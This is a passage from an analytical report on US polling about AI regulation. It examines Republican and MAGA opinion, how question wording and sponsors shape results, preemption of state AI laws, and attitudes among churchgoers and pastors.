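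The same people answered both questions. Since 61% of Republicans feared too much regulation of business and 62% feared too little regulation of AI, at least 23% must have held both views. The true share is probably larger. It would be 37% if the same 14% were unsure both times and nobody wanted more rules for business but fewer for AI.

The design of the poll may have widened the gap somewhat. Just before these two questions, respondents were asked whether they trusted technology companies to put safety first (58% of Republicans did not, and 18% did) and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy (74% of Republicans thought so). People who have just been thinking about the power of technology companies are more likely to want rules for them. The toplines also list the two answers in opposite orders for the two questions, with the one most Republicans chose first each time.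 Online respondents tend to favour the first option they see. Pollsters usually shuffle the options to cancel this out, but there is no mention of shuffling in the toplines. Still, effects of this kind are usually far smaller than 37 points.

A Republican can consistently worry that business is regulated too much and AI too little. Ordinary businesses already face many tax, labour and environmental rules, while AI developers face no comprehensive federal law, so a voter with both worries could want the same moderate level of regulation for each. The word "business" may also bring to mind a local employer, and "artificial intelligence" a few enormous companies. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

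Demand Progress also asked who should decide whether an advanced AI model is safe enough to release. Among Republicans, 82% said developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards first, and 9% would leave the decision to the developers. Democrats answered similarly, at 87% and 6%.

### Testing before release

Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters, not counting people who only lean Republican, on 8–10 May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbies for AI safeguards. When asked to choose among three approaches to overseeing advanced AI, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred that companies test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards at all (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026).

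The question on compulsory testing had no "not sure" option, although eight of the other nine questions did. The largest "not sure" share on any of those eight was 17%. Even if 17% of respondents had picked compulsory testing only because they had to pick something, 54% would still have chosen it willingly. The exact level of support is therefore uncertain, but the missing option does not account for the majority.

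By the time respondents reached this question, they had already answered four others. These covered:

- Whether they worried that terrorists or hostile governments could exploit AI, as 83% did.
- Whether they supported a plan that Trump was considering, under which the federal government would test advanced AI for national security risks before release. On this, 77% were in favour and 12% against.
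- Whether they agreed with Trump's remark on Fox News that AI needed some safeguards, as 89% did.
- Whether they sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had promised to "make sure that things stay safe", or David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who wanted to "let the private sector cook". Bessent won by 71% to 12%.

Republicans had heard twice that their president favoured precautions before they chose between mandatory and voluntary testing. None of the poll's questions included a drawback of testing, such as delay or a smaller lead over China.

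On 7 May, a day before Morning Consult began its poll, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank, asked about the same White House plan in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 90% of Trump voters supported the proposal to vet AI systems before release and 3% opposed it, compared with 79% and 5% of Kamala Harris voters.

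Trump's name probably accounts for only a little of that support. The institute also asked, without mentioning the White House, whether AI systems should be evaluated for national security and for their effects on children and families. Among all voters, 88% said yes to the first and 87% to the second, and Trump voters and Harris voters were equally supportive. Mentioning the White House in the other question may mainly have put off some Harris voters.

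Trump later took a more lenient approach. In late September 2026 he and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which he said the companies would "self-police", the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. In the May poll, 82% of Republicans had agreed that "Big Tech companies" should not be allowed to police themselves. The wording makes agreement more likely, because "Big Tech" has negative connotations and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given. The Georgia poll of 7–15 October is a fairer test because it offered a choice between government regulation and self-regulation. Even after the accord, 61% of the state's Republicans still chose government regulation.

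### Safety against innovation

In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026, respondents chose between "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" and "promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public" (Fox News (2026)). Among Republicans, 77% chose protecting public interests, compared with 83% of Democrats. Because both options state a drawback, the question is a harder test of support for regulation than any in the Morning Consult poll. A Democratic firm, Beacon Research, and a Republican firm, Shaw & Company Research, conducted the poll jointly, drawing respondents at random from a national voter file.

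In September, *Trump and AI* asked likely voters on web panels a shorter version of the question, whether they prioritised safety or innovation. Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%. The two polls recruited respondents and worded the choice differently, so their agreement is good evidence that roughly three-quarters of Republicans favour safety when asked to choose between it and innovation.

People who want protection from AI do not always want the federal government to provide it. In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI, and 28% named the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Another 11% said nobody should regulate it. In May 2026, 54% thought the industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. These figures are for all voters,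 but they show that some people who want AI regulated want the industry to regulate itself. Republicans are also wary of international rules. Six in ten wanted the United States to act independently of other countries when it regulates AI, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with them.

Republicans can be comfortable with a use of AI and still want a rule for it. In a March 2026 Fox News poll, 52% of Republicans were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, compared with 27% of Democrats, and MAGA Republicans were more comfortable than other Republicans. Yet at least nine in ten members of each party said a human must make the final decision about any strike that could kill people (Fox News).

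A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May 2026 asked whether US government policy would make sure that people used AI in appropriate ways, a question about trust rather than preference. Republicans were about evenly split, with 52% saying it would and 47% saying it would not (CBS News, 2026). The sample included about 610 Republicans, so CBS's published formula gives a margin of error of about ±5 points for each share. Only 12% of Republicans were certain that it would, and 80% of Democrats thought it would not.

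Republicans in the CBS poll were suspicious of AI companies but not hostile to them. Three-quarters said the companies were encouraging people to use AI to increase their own power, and 71% said they were doing it to replace human workers. But 79% also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, compared with 70% of Democrats.

### State laws and preemption

Republicans are much less united on preemption, which would block state AI laws. Congressional Republicans considered a ten-year moratorium on these laws in the 2025 budget bill, and that November they considered blocking them through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that authorises military spending. Several groups opposed to preemption commissioned polls.

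Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, surveyed 1,022 voters with the polling firm Echelon Insights in May 2025. It had led 77 organisations in asking Congress to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to *Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), 50% of Republicans opposed putting the ban in the budget bill and 31% supported it.

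The Institute for Family Studies, which also opposed the ban, asked 763 people who voted in 2024 whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Overall, 55% were opposed, 18% in favour and 27% not sure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points (Institute for Family Studies, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, 2025). In November the institute and YouGov asked about adding such a provision to a military spending bill. Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed, 25% in favour and 32% unsure (Institute for Family Studies).

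*Utah Poll*, by Toscano and Bailey, reports that the November survey had 1,000 respondents. If about 380 of them were Trump voters, the margin of error on the 18-point lead for opposition is around nine points, so the lead is real. But the poll cannot show whether the lead had shrunk since June.

Demand Progress asked several questions about preemption in the same month, and Republicans were more favourable. The table compares four of them with the results from the other two sponsors. Where a sponsor did not publish a "not sure" figure, the last column gives the remainder.

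| Poll, 2025 | Proposal in the question | For limiting states | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May, Republicans | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | 31 | 50 | 19 |
| Institute for Family Studies, November, Trump voters | Ban in a military spending bill | 25 | 43 | 32 |
| Demand Progress, November, Republicans | Bill that would prevent state AI laws | 41 | 47 | 11 |
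| Demand Progress, November, Republicans | Ban in the defence bill, with each party's argument | 44 | 32 | 25 |
| Demand Progress, November, Republicans | Single national standard, with no state additions | 46 | 38 | 16 |
| Demand Progress, November, Republicans | Federal standard that includes transparency rules | 40 | 44 | 16 |

When Demand Progress described a bill that only stopped states from regulating AI, slightly more Republicans opposed it than supported it. When the alternative to state laws was a single national standard, more Republicans preferred the national standard. This pattern would fit people who want AI regulated and care less about who does it. But if about four in ten respondents were Republicans, the leads of four or six points on these questions are within the margin of error, and the eight-point lead for a single national standard is barely outside it.

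Preemption had its clearest lead, 12 points, when respondents were told that Republicans wanted the measure and Democrats did not. The question also included an argument for each side, with the Republican one focused on national security and growth. When next asked whom they would blame if the dispute held up the defence bill, 64% of Republicans said the Democrats. Because respondents saw the party labels and arguments together, the poll does not show which influenced their answers.

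The number of respondents fell from 2,257 on the first question to 1,468 on the last, apparently because over a third quit the survey partway through. Those who stayed may be more interested in politics than those who left, so the last two rows of the table are the least reliable.

Republican opposition to preemption was higher when a question mentioned children. Common Sense Media found that 95% of Republicans were concerned about children seeing highly sexualised AI-generated content. When told that preemption could undo protections for children online, 68% of Republicans said Congress should not stop states from regulating AI and technology, 18 points more than had opposed the ban itself. In September 2025 the Institute for Family Studies asked 2,000 people whether Congress should prioritise making AI chatbots safer for children or helping the AI industry grow, and they chose children's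 safety by nine to one. Few parents would choose the industry, and a voter can choose children's safety and still want a single national law.

### What sponsors can do to a poll

Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November 2025 for TechNet, a trade association of technology companies. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% preferred "a single national development policy" for AI and 29% preferred 50 states "mandating their own development policies". TechNet did not publish results by party, but so large a majority must include many Republicans.

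Demand Progress, by contrast, found that 53% of all voters wanted states to be able to add to a federal minimum, while 34% wanted a single national standard that states could not add to. Both results can be accurate, because TechNet did not offer the option of letting states add to a federal minimum. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In TechNet's poll, someone with that view would have had to choose between national regulation and regulation by 50 separate states, and many would reasonably choose national regulation.

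TechNet also primed respondents before first asking whether they wanted a single national policy. Two questions earlier, they had rated a statement that a single national standard was important for keeping the United States competitive, and they had already considered the possibility that China was winning. After the first ask, they answered twelve more questions, nearly all of which contained arguments against separate state laws, yet the share wanting a single policy rose only from 71% to 75%. The shift may have been small because most people open to the argument had accepted it before TechNet first asked.

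Campaigners can also choose where to poll. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, opposed the preemption bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan were writing in 2026. In May it polled 866 likely voters in Obernolte's California district and 637 in Trahan's Massachusetts district (Tech Oversight Project (2026)). The results can put pressure on the two representatives, but they are weak evidence of Republican opinion nationally.

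Sponsors have the most freedom to frame survey results when they write the press release. The Institute for Family Studies announced in November that majorities across parties rejected preemption, but only a plurality of Trump voters, 43%, did. TechNet said in its summary that voters did not want state and local authorities to set "security standards" for AI. The survey question was about "national security standards", a role that voters would much more readily deny to state and local authorities.

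Demand Progress made a more serious mistake in *Dem & Indy Voters Want Leaders to Fight Big Tech’s Push*, which reported that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption. According to the toplines, the pollster asked that question only of the 747 people who had called themselves Democrats. The "independents" were about a tenth of that group, judging by the totals, whom the pollster classed as independent on some other basis. They do not represent independent voters in general. The release also led with Democrats and independents, although the reversal among Republicans was more surprising.

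A poll's sponsor makes much less difference on the broad question of whether there should be more regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Democratic-aligned polling project Navigator Research, found in October 2026 that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. Demand Progress found 62% worried about too little regulation. Organisations without a stake in the outcome got only slightly lower figures, with 59% in Quinnipiac's poll, 58% in Annenberg's and 54% in one by ABC News and its partners. Among all voters, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put support for government regulation at nearly two-thirds in September, close to Navigator's 66%, although Rasmussen's polls usually show better results for Republicans than other firms' do.

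The more specific the policy in a poll question, the more the result depends on how the sponsor describes it. The 71% support for compulsory testing is harder to check than the broad figures because neither Fox News nor CBS published a question on testing in May. It is consistent with the 77% in Fox's poll who favored protecting the public even if that hinders innovation, but that question did not mention a law.

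### What "not sure" means

In the Institute for Family Studies' November poll, 43% of Trump voters opposed preemption, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. If the unsure voters split in the same proportions as the rest, about 63% of Trump voters would oppose it. If they all sided with the White House, 57% would support it. Preemption had few committed supporters among Trump voters, but the poll cannot show how they would vote after a campaign on the subject.

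Some of the difference between polls comes from how easily people could remain undecided. The institute offered "not sure" alongside support and opposition, and a third of Trump voters chose it. Demand Progress asked which of two statements came closer to people's view, and only 11% of Republicans were unsure. TechNet did not offer a "not sure" option on its main question. Fox News interviewers pressed anyone who wanted both safety and innovation to choose one, and fewer than 1% of voters were left without an answer. Pressing people shows which way they lean, but it counts a passing preference the same as a firm conviction.

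Republicans are also more certain about some parts of AI policy than others. In the Morning Consult poll, 2% were unsure whether they worried about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, while 17% could not choose between Bessent and Sacks. Most people can picture a dangerous product and a safety test, but to judge preemption they need some idea of which laws states have passed and what Congress would put in their place.

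Many Republicans are unsure about the president's record on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance in office, 23% disapproved and none were unsure. On his handling of AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. The poll began two days after Trump publicly played down Amodei's warning, yet only 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation ahead of safety, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% did not know. Since 73% of them put safety first themselves, many may not have noticed that the president they support disagrees with them on AI.

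## Differences among Republicans: MAGA identity, populist attitudes, age and class

MAGA voters are somewhat less worried about AI than other Trump voters, even though some of the loudest conservative criticism of Trump's AI policy has come from within the MAGA movement. When the White House opposed an AI safety bill that a Republican legislator had introduced in Utah, some people in the movement questioned the president's friendliness to large technology companies, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). Devotion to the movement is a separate trait from populist hostility to elites, which pollsters have measured far less often.

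### MAGA voters and other Trump voters

In a poll Politico published in May 2026, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles and let companies work out the rest. Those are quite different policies, and someone who chose broad principles might be content with a voluntary accord like the one Trump signed that September. The polling firm Public First apparently did the interviews in April, the month given in Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026).

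Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to say the federal government should regulate AI (59% to 51%) and slightly less likely to choose the states (24% to 27%). This fits Demand Progress's finding that Republicans lean towards a single national standard, though people can prefer federal rules without wanting to strike down state ones. Among Trump voters, 42% said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks and 42% said the reverse. Similar shares of Trump voters (46%) and Harris voters (49%) told Politico that AI was developing too quickly.

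Politico reported answers to three questions separately for Trump voters who identified as MAGA and those who did not, and on all three the MAGA voters were more accepting of the administration's position. Among MAGA voters, 42% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 51% of the others. 55% of MAGA voters said the administration had done enough to ensure that the United States leads the world in AI, compared with 43% of the others. MAGA voters split evenly on whether to put safety ahead of beating China, while 54% of the others chose safety.

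The spring poll probably had few respondents in each camp. In a Politico survey of 2,098 adults in November 2025, 55% of Trump voters identified as MAGA and about 38% did not, according to the news aggregator Particle's *Poll Finds MAGA-Non-MAGA Split in Trump’s 2024 Coalition as Approval Slips*. If the spring poll was about as large and included 700 Trump voters, roughly 385 identified as MAGA and 265 did not. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about eight points for a simple random sample, and nine with a design effect like that of Pew's panel. The two 12-point gaps are therefore probably real, and the nine-point gap on jobs is borderline.

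Worry about jobs is spread across both camps, even if the gap between them is taken at face value. If the camps were in the same proportions as in November, MAGA voters would make up 59% of the two groups combined and 54% of those in the two groups who expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 implies a gap of similar size. It found that 57% of MAGA Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 53% of all Republicans. If six in ten Republicans identified as MAGA, as in the ABC News poll, about 47% of the rest were favourable (0.6 × 57 + 0.4 × 47 = 53). Rounding in the published figures could move that estimate by two points either way.

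MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans differ far more over Trump than over AI. Marquette University (2026) interviewed 413 Republicans in May and found that 93% of those with a favourable view of MAGA approved of his performance as president, compared with 36% of the rest. Politico's November survey found a 30-point gap on health costs. The table compares these results with those on AI.

| Poll | Answer | MAGA | Others | Gap |
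|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquette University, May 2026, Republicans | Approve of Trump's performance | 93 | 36 | 57 |
| Particle, on Politico's November 2025 survey, Trump voters | Trust Republicans more to lower health costs | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| Politico, spring 2026, Trump voters | The administration has done enough to ensure the US leads on AI | 55 | 43 | 12 |
| Politico, spring 2026, Trump voters | Make AI safe, even if China develops it faster | 42 | 54 | 12 |
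| Fox News, April 2026, Republicans | Favourable opinion of AI | 57 | about 47 | about 10 |
| Politico, spring 2026, Trump voters | AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42 | 51 | 9 |

### Who accepts the MAGA label

The size of the MAGA camp depends on the question. Marquette found that 72% of Republicans had a favourable view of MAGA. Brookings' *MAGA Republicans won the party but may lose the future* (2026) reports that 62% identified as MAGA in surveys by *The Economist* and YouGov in May 2026, up from 38% in September 2022. The Republican polling firm Cygnal (2026) distinguishes "traditional conservatives" from "Trump Republicans", and in August the traditional conservatives made up 55% of the party, which left the Trump wing at less than half.

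The growth of the label since 2022 also makes it risky to compare MAGA opinion over time. Many of today's MAGA Republicans did not use the label four years ago, and those who still reject it may be more unhappy with the president than the much larger group that rejected it then. *How Dissatisfied Trump Voters View the State of the Country* (2026), by the non-partisan Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), reports that 19% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 viewed him unfavourably in May 2026, up from 10% in February 2025. Voters who have turned against Trump over prices or the war in Iran may well also say that his administration has not done enough on AI. That could explain much of the gap on Politico's question about the administration, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap on jobs, which concerns AI's effect on employment rather than Trump's performance.

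### How loyalty could lower concern

Voters who trust Trump may worry less about AI because he is enthusiastic about it. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that leaders in government and the media shape the public's political views. Later work by Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa suggested that leaders' cues have the most influence when an issue is complex, when people know little about it, or when the leader seems to share their beliefs, according to *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to legal immigration. AI policy is complex and unfamiliar to most voters, so loyal Republicans are probably open to Trump's cues on it.

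Trump's cues can only influence people who notice them, though, and fewer than half of Republicans in the September poll *Trump and AI* thought that he put innovation ahead of safety. His cues have also been mixed. When Morning Consult described federal testing of AI as a plan Trump was considering, 77% of Republican voters supported it. If loyalty to Trump makes MAGA voters relaxed about AI, it could also make them favour strict rules if he called for them.

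Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, and suggested that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Americans in his party. But people are poor judges of how their own opinions have changed. Republicans' answers to Pew's question barely changed over nearly the same year, though shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

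Partisan loyalty shows most clearly in answers about the government's competence. When Joe Biden was president, Republicans were far more doubtful than Democrats that the government could regulate AI properly, the Fox journalist Kasperowicz reported in *Regulate AI?*. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats thought it could (Fox News' *Lawmakers debate AI regulation in Trump's spending bill* (2025)). In January 2026 the figure was 57% among MAGA supporters and 36% among all voters, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Republicans may be no more comfortable with AI than before, but they trust the regulator more, which gives them less reason to fear the technology.

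### Why populist attitudes could raise it

Researchers usually divide populist attitudes into three parts. *Conspiracy Mentality*, a study of voting behaviour, lists them as anti-elitism, a preference for popular sovereignty, and a belief that ordinary people share the same values and interests. Anti-elitism gives the most obvious reason to fear AI, since nobody voted for the companies building systems to replace workers. *Attitudes towards AI*, a study of personality and opinion, describes a more extreme view, the conspiracy theory that those in power want to replace certain people with intelligent machines.

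There are also reasons to expect little effect, or the opposite one. These scales measure anti-elitism mostly as distrust of politicians, so someone who despises the heads of technology companies could still score low. A populist who distrusts experts may dismiss warnings about AI because they come from scientists and executives. Populists may also doubt that the government would write rules in ordinary people's interests, which would reduce their support for regulation without reducing their worry about AI.

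According to *Conspiracy Mentality Predicts Public Opposition to Foreign Trade*, populists and people prone to conspiracy theories are both suspicious of powerful elites, but populists want politics to follow the will of the people, while people prone to conspiracy theories tend to feel superior to their fellow citizens because they think they have seen through a plot. A study that links conspiracy thinking to dislike of AI would therefore be only indirect evidence about populists.

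If loyalty lowers concern and populism raises it, a poll that measures only MAGA identity mixes the two effects. In a simple model, with concern measured in percentage points,

gap = L + P × D

Here the gap is MAGA voters' concern minus other Trump voters' concern, and L is the part of the gap due to loyalty. P is how much more concerned strong populists are than other people with the same attitude to MAGA. D is the share of strong populists among MAGA voters minus their share among other Trump voters.

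Politico's finding that MAGA voters are nine points less concerned about jobs is equally compatible with a larger or a smaller effect of loyalty. Suppose, for illustration, that strong populists are 20 points more concerned than others and make up 60% of MAGA voters but 40% of the rest. Populism would then raise concern among MAGA voters by four points relative to the rest, so loyalty would have to lower it by 13 points to produce the nine-point gap. But if MAGA voters have become less suspicious of the political elite now that their own leader runs the government, the proportions could be reversed. Populism would then account for four points of the gap and loyalty for only five.

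Separating the effects of MAGA identity and populist attitudes on views of AI would take a survey that measured all three in the same people. The evidence on populist attitudes is thin, and the nearest academic studies measure related things. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 online survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust in government and in AI companies predicted support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. It measured trust in companies and trust in government separately, while populism scales tend not to distinguish them. But it only controlled for political orientation, so it did not test whether distrust predicts that support differently among conservatives.

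Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI varied with their general trust in science, whether they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. Distrust of science overlaps with populism, because hostility to elites often extends to experts. But people can distrust scientists for religious reasons, or over vaccines, without believing that a corrupt elite runs the country.

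### Distrust of technology companies

Distrust of technology companies is the part of anti-elitism most relevant to AI, and it is common among conservatives but not distinctive to them. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI Rules* (2025) reports a poll that Tavern Research conducted for Demand Progress. In that poll, 18% of Republicans trusted the companies to put safety first, compared with 8% of Democrats and 9% of independents. Among Republicans, 74% said the companies had too much influence over AI policy, compared with 81% of Democrats.

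Three-quarters of Republicans express distrust of technology companies, so a question about it does little to distinguish one kind of Republican from another. A definition of populism based only on this distrust would cover most of the party, including many people who reject the MAGA label. The distrust may also depend on party loyalty, since in Pew's surveys doubts about the companies eased among Republicans after Trump's return to office and grew among Democrats.

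### Age, sex, education and income

Published tables usually show results by party and by age but not by age within each party. For example, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 people by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that supports AI safeguards, lists results for 368 Trump voters and, separately, for 215 people aged 18 to 34 and 306 aged 65 or over (AIPI, 2026). If Trump voters had the same age mix as the whole sample, only about 79 would be under 35 and 112 would be 65 or over. A difference between these younger and older Trump voters would have to exceed about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance in a simple random sample, and about 19 points with a design effect of 1.7.

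Few polls report figures for demographic groups within the party, but Fox News's January 2026 poll found that 55% of Republican men were confident that the government could regulate AI properly. Fox did not list Republicans as a whole among the groups with a confident majority, which suggests that Republican women were less confident.

Among voters of all parties, young people tend to dislike AI more but feel less urgency about regulating it. In the NBC News poll reported by Newsmax, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones by 44 points among voters aged 18 to 34, compared with 20 points among all voters. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more worried than people over 60 about the speed of AI development (Los Angeles Times). Yet in May 2026, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. The gap was wider on protecting the public ahead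 of innovation, which 66% of the younger group and 88% of the older group favored (Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026)).

Party differences cannot explain that 22-point age gap. The share who put protection first ranged only from 77% of Republicans to 83% of Democrats, with independents in between. If age made no difference within these groups, the share among young voters would also fall within that range, whatever their mix of parties. Young people in at least one group must therefore be much less likely than their elders to put protection first, and young Republicans could well be among them. This reasoning does not work for AP-NORC's question about speed, because the parties were 22 points apart on it and young adults lean Democratic.

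Higher-income voters are more favourable to AI. In Fox's April poll, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed it favourably, compared with 43% of all voters. Republicans averaged 53%, so party alone would not quite explain the higher-income figure even if all of those voters were Republicans. Income therefore probably matters within at least one party. Women without a college degree were among the most negative groups, with 60% viewing AI unfavourably.

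In Fox's December 2025 poll, 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more expected AI to widen income inequality, compared with 37% of those earning less (Fox News). This fits poorly with a populist explanation of the figures above, in which working-class voters fear that AI will enrich other people at their expense. More than four in ten Republicans expected the gap to widen, as did similar shares of Democrats and independents.

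## What Christian research organisations find among churchgoers and pastors

Christian research organisations interview more churchgoers than general pollsters do, and they also interview pastors. Most of their questions about AI concern the Bible, preaching and church life, subjects that polls of Republican and Trump voters rarely cover.

Three of these organisations have published national results. Lifeway Research surveyed Protestant churchgoers and pastors. Barna Group surveyed adults, identified the practising Christians among them, and surveyed Protestant pastors separately. Its partner was Gloo, which runs a technology platform for ministry leaders. The American Bible Society, a charity that promotes Bible reading, surveys a probability panel each January for its State of the Bible report and added questions on AI in 2024.

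| Survey | Interviews | People | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible Society, adults | 4–23 January 2024 | 2,506 | Online, probability panel |
| Lifeway, Protestant churchgoers | 2–7 September 2025 | 1,200 | Online, pre-recruited panel with quotas |
| Lifeway, Protestant pastors | 2–24 September 2025 | 1,003 | Telephone, random sample of churches |
| Barna, adults | November 2025 | 1,514 | Online, with quotas |
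| Barna, Protestant pastors | December 2025 | 442 | Online, with quotas |
| Bible Society, adults | 8–27 January 2026 | 2,649 | Online and telephone, same probability panel |

These groups overlap with conservatives but are not identical to them. Grey Matter Research, a polling firm, and Infinity Concepts, a marketing firm, surveyed 1,039 evangelicals around the start of 2024. About two-thirds called themselves conservative, 24% placed themselves in the middle and 12% were liberal, according to The Washington Times (2024). Figures for evangelicals therefore include many people whose politics differ from those of the average Trump voter.

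### Concern for Christianity

Lifeway Research found that 61% of the churchgoers it surveyed agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity," about half of them strongly, while 28% disagreed and 11% were not sure. Among churchgoers who passed Lifeway's four-statement test of evangelical belief, 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of the rest.

Those two percentages average 61% only if about half the sample passed the test, which would put roughly 600 people in each group. With the design effect implied by Lifeway's published margin of error, the 12-point gap has a margin of about six points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is harder to interpret, because people with strong evangelical beliefs have more reason to care about anything that might affect Christianity.

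Concern varied more with belief than with attendance. Of those who attended one to three times a month, 31% said they were not concerned, compared with 26% of those who went more often. Concern varied about as much by denomination as by belief, at 64% among Presbyterian and Reformed churchgoers, 62% among Baptists and 48% among Methodists. It was higher among churchgoers with some college education (67%) than among those with a bachelor's degree (56%).

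Despite their concern about AI, churchgoers were almost evenly divided over pastors using it to help prepare sermons, with 44% seeing nothing wrong with this and 43% disagreeing. Among evangelicals by belief, 40% saw nothing wrong with it, compared with 49% of other churchgoers. Only 42% of churchgoers would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI. Half or slightly more of those under 50 wanted one, compared with a third of those aged 65 and over.

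Pastors had more specific worries. Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six possible concerns about using AI tools for ministry, and pastors could choose as many as they liked:

- AI-generated content must be edited on the assumption that it contains errors (84%).
- It is hard to ensure that AI tools use only reliable sources (81%).
- The programming may contain biases (76%).
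- Users are not disclosing AI's part in their work (62%).
- AI content drawn from other sources is plagiarism (59%).
- God has always shared his Word through people, and AI is not a person (55%).

Pastors were responding to concerns they had been given, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be for an open question. The ranking is more informative. Most of the concerns are ones a newspaper editor or university teacher might share, and the most theological of the six came last. Evangelical pastors chose it more often than mainline pastors, who belong to the older and generally more liberal Protestant denominations, but only by 58% to 51%. Mainline pastors were more likely to object to plagiarism, by 65% to 56%.

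Black pastors were less likely than white pastors to choose several of these concerns, including unreliable sources (67% compared with 82%) and undisclosed use (49% compared with 63%). They were also less likely to be ignoring AI (6% compared with 20%). A poll of pastors or evangelicals that is mostly white will probably find more resistance to AI than one with a larger Black share.

### Pastors compared with their congregations

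Barna asked pastors and practising Christians the same questions, so their answers can be compared. The table draws on Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* and *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, and on Christian Today's report on the same research.

| Answer | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| AI is making the world a better place | 55 | 62 |
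| AI is a threat | 72 | 57 |
| AI is biased | 79 | 54 |
| Would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually | 12 | 48 |
| Positive about AI interpreting Scripture | 29 | 58 |
| Positive about AI writing sermons | 27 | 58 |
| Positive about AI in spiritual counselling | 10 | 47 |
| Concerned about AI misinterpreting Scripture | 94 | 83 |
| Concerned about AI acting as a replacement for God | 79 | 65 |
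| Concerned about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | 63 | 72 |

Pastors were more wary than practising Christians on every line except the last. Practising Christians worried more about pastors being replaced, which suggests that pastors were not mainly protecting their own position. The two groups differed most on AI taking over spiritual work, and by only seven points on AI's general effect on the world.

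Barna also asked how AI should handle a Bible passage that Christians interpret in different ways. Six in ten pastors wanted it to explain the main interpretations without choosing one, compared with 26% of practising Christians (Christian Today's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*). Another 26% of practising Christians wanted AI to say which interpretation was best, compared with 10% of pastors. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, told Baptist Press that seminary trains pastors to weigh competing commentaries, and that AI poses many of the same problems (The Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026)). He worried more that thousands of pastors relying on the same tools would arrive at the same easy answers.

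Barna's two samples are not fully comparable, because all the pastors were Protestant while the practising Christians include Catholics, and the surveys took place a month apart with different quotas. But these details can't explain differences of 30 points or more.

Pastors could influence how their congregations view AI, but few seem ready to do so. About a third of practising Christians would welcome their pastor's advice on new technology, while 12% of pastors felt comfortable teaching about AI, according to Christianity Daily's *One in Three American Christians Say AI Spiritual Advice Is as Trustworthy*. Pastors also use AI less. In their personal lives, 21% used it often or very often, compared with 44% of practising Christians (Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*).

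### Two opposite findings about practising Christians

In 2024, practising Christians and people who engage closely with the Bible were more likely than the general public to expect AI's bad results to outweigh the good, according to American Bible Society's *New Study Indicates More Fear than Hope in Regard to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Among Americans overall, only one in four was optimistic about AI's impact (Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024)).

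Barna found the reverse less than two years later. In November 2025, 62% of practising Christians said AI was making the world a better place and 66% said it was improving their own lives, compared with 53% of all adults on both questions. Holliday (2026), in *Study*, reports that practising Christians also used AI more at work, with 39% using it often or very often, compared with 26% of all adults. Yet 57% of practising Christians called AI a threat, the same share as in the whole population.

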